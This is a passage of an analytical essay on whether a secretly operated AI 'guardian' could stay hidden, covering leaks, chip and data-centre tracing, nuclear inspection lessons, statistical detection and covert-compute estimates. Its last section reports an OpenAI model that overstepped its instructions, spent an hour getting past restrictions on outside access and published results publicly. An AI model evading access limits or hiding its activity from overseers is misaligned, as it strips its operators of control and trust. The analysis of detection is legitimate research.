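More discreet stewards therefore help much less if outsiders can find the guardian on their own. Lowering the leak rate from Grimes's high figure to his low one raises the secret's median lifetime from 57 years to 3,400 if outsiders never find the guardian, but only from 21 to 34 if they have a 2 percent chance of finding it each year.

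The cap assumes that the hazard really is 2 percent a year. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be 4 percent or zero, with zero meaning that outsiders can't find the guardian at all. The average is still 2 percent at the start, but the chance of lasting a century with silent stewards is 51 percent instead of 14 percent. Nobody has measured $d$ for anything like a guardian, so this second case may better reflect what we know.

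### Chips, power and buildings

Any AI needs hardware, which is why the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for checking what AI developers do. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) adds that most of the chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which use entire power plants' worth of electricity. Analysts can estimate a site's power use by counting the fans on its cooling units in satellite pictures, but the estimate can be off by a factor of two either way.

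Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much hardware can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many AI chips reached China in violation of American export controls. Indictments and press investigations pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip). Epoch's median estimate of the true total was 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public evidence covers a little under half of the median estimate, even though governments and journalists were already investigating the trade.

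Nobody knows how much hardware a guardian would need. Training a powerful AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, and an existing guardian might not need training again. If it needed only a few thousand chips, a search for giant buildings would probably miss it.

A hidden guardian might also run in a building that everyone knows about. A leading AI company's data centres run thousands of legitimate jobs, and a satellite picture can't show which job is which. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every wire into and out of a data centre to record a hash of the traffic, a short code that commits the operator to the data without revealing it. An auditor could later demand the original data, confirm that it matched the hash, and have a secure facility check it against the rules. The aim is to make it infeasible for an operator to secretly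 send out the results of undisclosed work through those wires.

That would be directly relevant to a guardian, which has to send something out to steer anything. But the scheme is a proposal for future international agreements, and it would work only where an operator had accepted the devices. Its designers also had human cheats in mind, and nobody can yet test whether the devices would work against a superintelligence.

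### Purchases, people and rival services

Buying equipment exposes a secret project to people who have no idea what it is for. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of Syria, whose atomic energy agency bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006. Syria said the barite was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. The agency stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that inspectors later judged very likely to have been a secret reactor. The paperwork was good evidence, but the inspectors reached their conclusion several years after the bombing.

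Suppliers may also talk. In written testimony to a congressional committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen said that in mid-2024 journalists at *The Information* had interviewed participants in eight networks smuggling H100 chips. Each network provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. The participants knew about the smuggling but may not have known what their customers did with the chips. A supplier like this who sold chips to a guardian could expose the purchase without being in on the guardian's secret.

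Staff leave traces as well. If a group of well-known researchers stopped publishing at the same time, outsiders might infer that they had begun secret work, as Flerov inferred in 1942 from the missing papers on fission.

Rival intelligence services would be the most capable searchers, because they can combine all these clues and add their own. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a major adversary could target a secret AI project. Its hackers would attack the network while its recruiters approached people at every level of the organisation, and other specialists would study the site's power use and electromagnetic emissions for information about the models inside. A study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, found that intruders could steal or spy on closely guarded models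 even at the most advanced centres under construction.

A guardian would presumably defend its hardware better than today's companies do. But searching is also likely to get easier, since Mulligan expects AI to make technical spying cheap and widely available, though he also expects it to give analysts much more noise and disinformation to sort through. A rival that found the guardian might tell nobody, so the public could be much less likely than a foreign government to find out in any given year.

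### Traces in the events themselves

A guardian that prevents disasters makes them rarer, and outsiders could notice the change. Nobody has direct evidence about this kind of discovery, so this section reasons only from a simple model.

Suppose that some kind of accident happens $\mu$ times a year on average, at random, and that the guardian prevents a share $f$ of them. After $T$ years, $f\mu T$ accidents are missing. The count would vary by about $\sqrt{\mu T}$ anyway, through chance alone. If statisticians take notice when the shortfall is three times that variation, they need to watch for

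$$T = \frac{9}{f^2\mu}$$

years. For a kind of accident that normally happens 100 times a year, the results are:

| Share prevented | Time until the shortfall stands out |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 4 months |
| 10% | 9 years |
| 5% | 36 years |
| 1% | 900 years |

Because $f$ is squared, a guardian that prevents twice as many accidents becomes noticeable four times as fast.

Very rare disasters are an exception. If a type of catastrophe would otherwise happen once every 50 years on average, and the guardian prevented every one, it would take about 150 years for the probability of seeing none by luck to fall below 5 percent. Statistics would therefore be poor at revealing a guardian that prevented only catastrophes, unlike one that also reduced everyday illness and accidents, which would be much easier to detect.

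Discovery would be harder than the model suggests. Statisticians need to know how many accidents to expect, and if the guardian had been at work since before the records began, the normal rate would already include its effects. Anyone who tracked 1,000 unrelated kinds of event would also find about one shortfall of this size by chance. Even a real shortfall would show only that something had changed. People who saw fewer plane crashes would probably credit better engineering, much as the Germans found other explanations for their losses while the British were reading Enigma.

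A single trace could reveal more than decades of statistics. To steer events, a guardian would have to send messages, move money or alter records, and any of these could lead a puzzled observer to investigate. Outside researchers found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki in 2026 from the agents' edits, without needing to know how many edits a wiki normally gets.

### What nuclear inspectors missed

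The best record of how outsiders find hidden state programmes comes from nuclear arms control. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, nearly every state without nuclear weapons promised not to make them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while party to the treaty. None is publicly known to have acquired one while still a member.

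The inspectors deserve only part of the credit. Their original agreements covered the sites that governments declared, and they did that job well, since no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under these safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the inspectors missed. Iraq's programme operated in buildings next to declared ones. It came close to producing a weapon, and the inspectors learned of it only after the US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991.

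The negotiators had left this gap partly because they assumed national intelligence agencies would find any secret sites and report them. After Iraq, dozens of states accepted a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location and take samples. The IAEA found unexplained uranium particles at three sites in Iran while working under the protocol. Baker knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while under the protocol, so it has hardly been tested against the problem it was designed for.

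The IAEA also still depends on outside help because it has no comprehensive method of its own for finding undeclared sites. Baker considers tips from intelligence agencies irreplaceable. Those agencies rely partly on spies, whistle-blowers and careless accomplices, so some of the successes in the nuclear record came from leaks. Nobody can estimate $d$ from that record without knowing how many did.

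Baker acknowledges that a nuclear programme kept secret well enough would be missing from the record. He gives two reasons to think such programmes are rare. States that want a bomb for deterrence or prestige have to let others know they have it, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Advertising a steward-only guardian would defeat its purpose, so only the second reason applies to it.

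Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation. A swab can pick up uranium particles long after the equipment has gone, whereas a chip leaves no such residue. But advanced chips come from so few factories that inspectors could start counting them there.

### Estimates for covert AI projects

The most detailed attempt to apply this kind of thinking to AI accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The scenario is a recommendation, called Plan A, rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to control the supply of new AI chips, locate existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. They use the agreement to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

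A supplement to the scenario estimates how much AI computing power China could hide, according to a reader who quotes it in a comment on the project's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. It assumes that the Americans carry out the plan competently and that an equally competent Chinese effort to divert chips begins a year before the deal. With 80 percent confidence, it estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the scenario, says 98.5 percent of existing chips could be found, which would leave 1.5 percent hidden, just above that range.

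Such a project would be slow. The follow-up post estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing slows a rapid, AI-driven takeoff about sixfold, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with 1 percent of the computing would be about 36 times slower, and four months of progress would take it about 12 years. This fits Astral Codex Ten's report that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

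Another reader, on the AI Futures Project's blog, quotes its estimate that a covert project would have less than a 10 percent chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win. The chance of staying undetected could be much higher, at nearly two in three if an undetected project had a 15 percent chance of being fast enough. The reader also objects that China might gain from a covert project even if it failed, because the deal would be slowing America down. If governments reason this way, they will keep searching for each other's projects and might find a guardian while looking for something else.

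These estimates apply only in part to a guardian. They concern a project that must still build a superintelligence with hidden chips, and that would probably fail in large part because it would be slow. A guardian that already existed would not have that problem. A reader of the follow-up post objects to the estimates on similar grounds, arguing that if running a human brain takes one petaflop (a thousand trillion calculations per second), 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million brains. The brain figure is only a guess, but it suggests that 1 percent of the world's chips might be plenty for a system that no longer needed to grow.

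The estimates also assume an agreement that does not exist. For now, a government would have to search without the other government's permission. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to do this, and that government and industry build a data centre to show that outsiders can verify what happens inside one. The AI Futures Project says its team disagreed about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

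Its follow-up post also expresses hope for reliable lie detectors. These would help more than better satellites in finding a hidden guardian, because investigators could learn the secret from a steward who didn't intend to reveal it, though they would first need a reason to question her.

### When the AI gives itself away

A guardian could also reveal itself. Current AI systems have already published things that their developers wanted kept internal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that OpenAI had set to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions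 on outside access, then published its method.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. An outsider could likewise notice a guardian's slip even if it were public only briefly, and that outsider might be another AI.

The incident is weak evidence about a superintelligence. The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that further training reduced the problem. A system far more capable than any person would presumably understand which instruction its stewards meant it to follow. If it published something anyway, it would probably have decided to, and we can't infer much about that decision from the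 frequency of mistakes in 2026.

A guardian's deliberate disclosure would also be harder to dismiss than a steward's, because the guardian could hand over its records and demonstrate its abilities to anyone who doubted it.

Accidents might still matter because a guardian would act so often. If it took a million actions a day, it would have to give itself away in fewer than one in 36 billion of them to keep the yearly risk of accidental disclosure below 1 percent. No human organisation has a comparable record, though a superintelligence might check its work far more carefully than people do.

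Present systems are a better guide to the period before a guardian becomes superintelligent. Its developers would first have to train and test weaker versions, which could make the kind of mistake OpenAI's model made. Accidental disclosure would therefore be most likely at the start, when the AI was least able to avoid mistakes and its developers were still learning what it might do.
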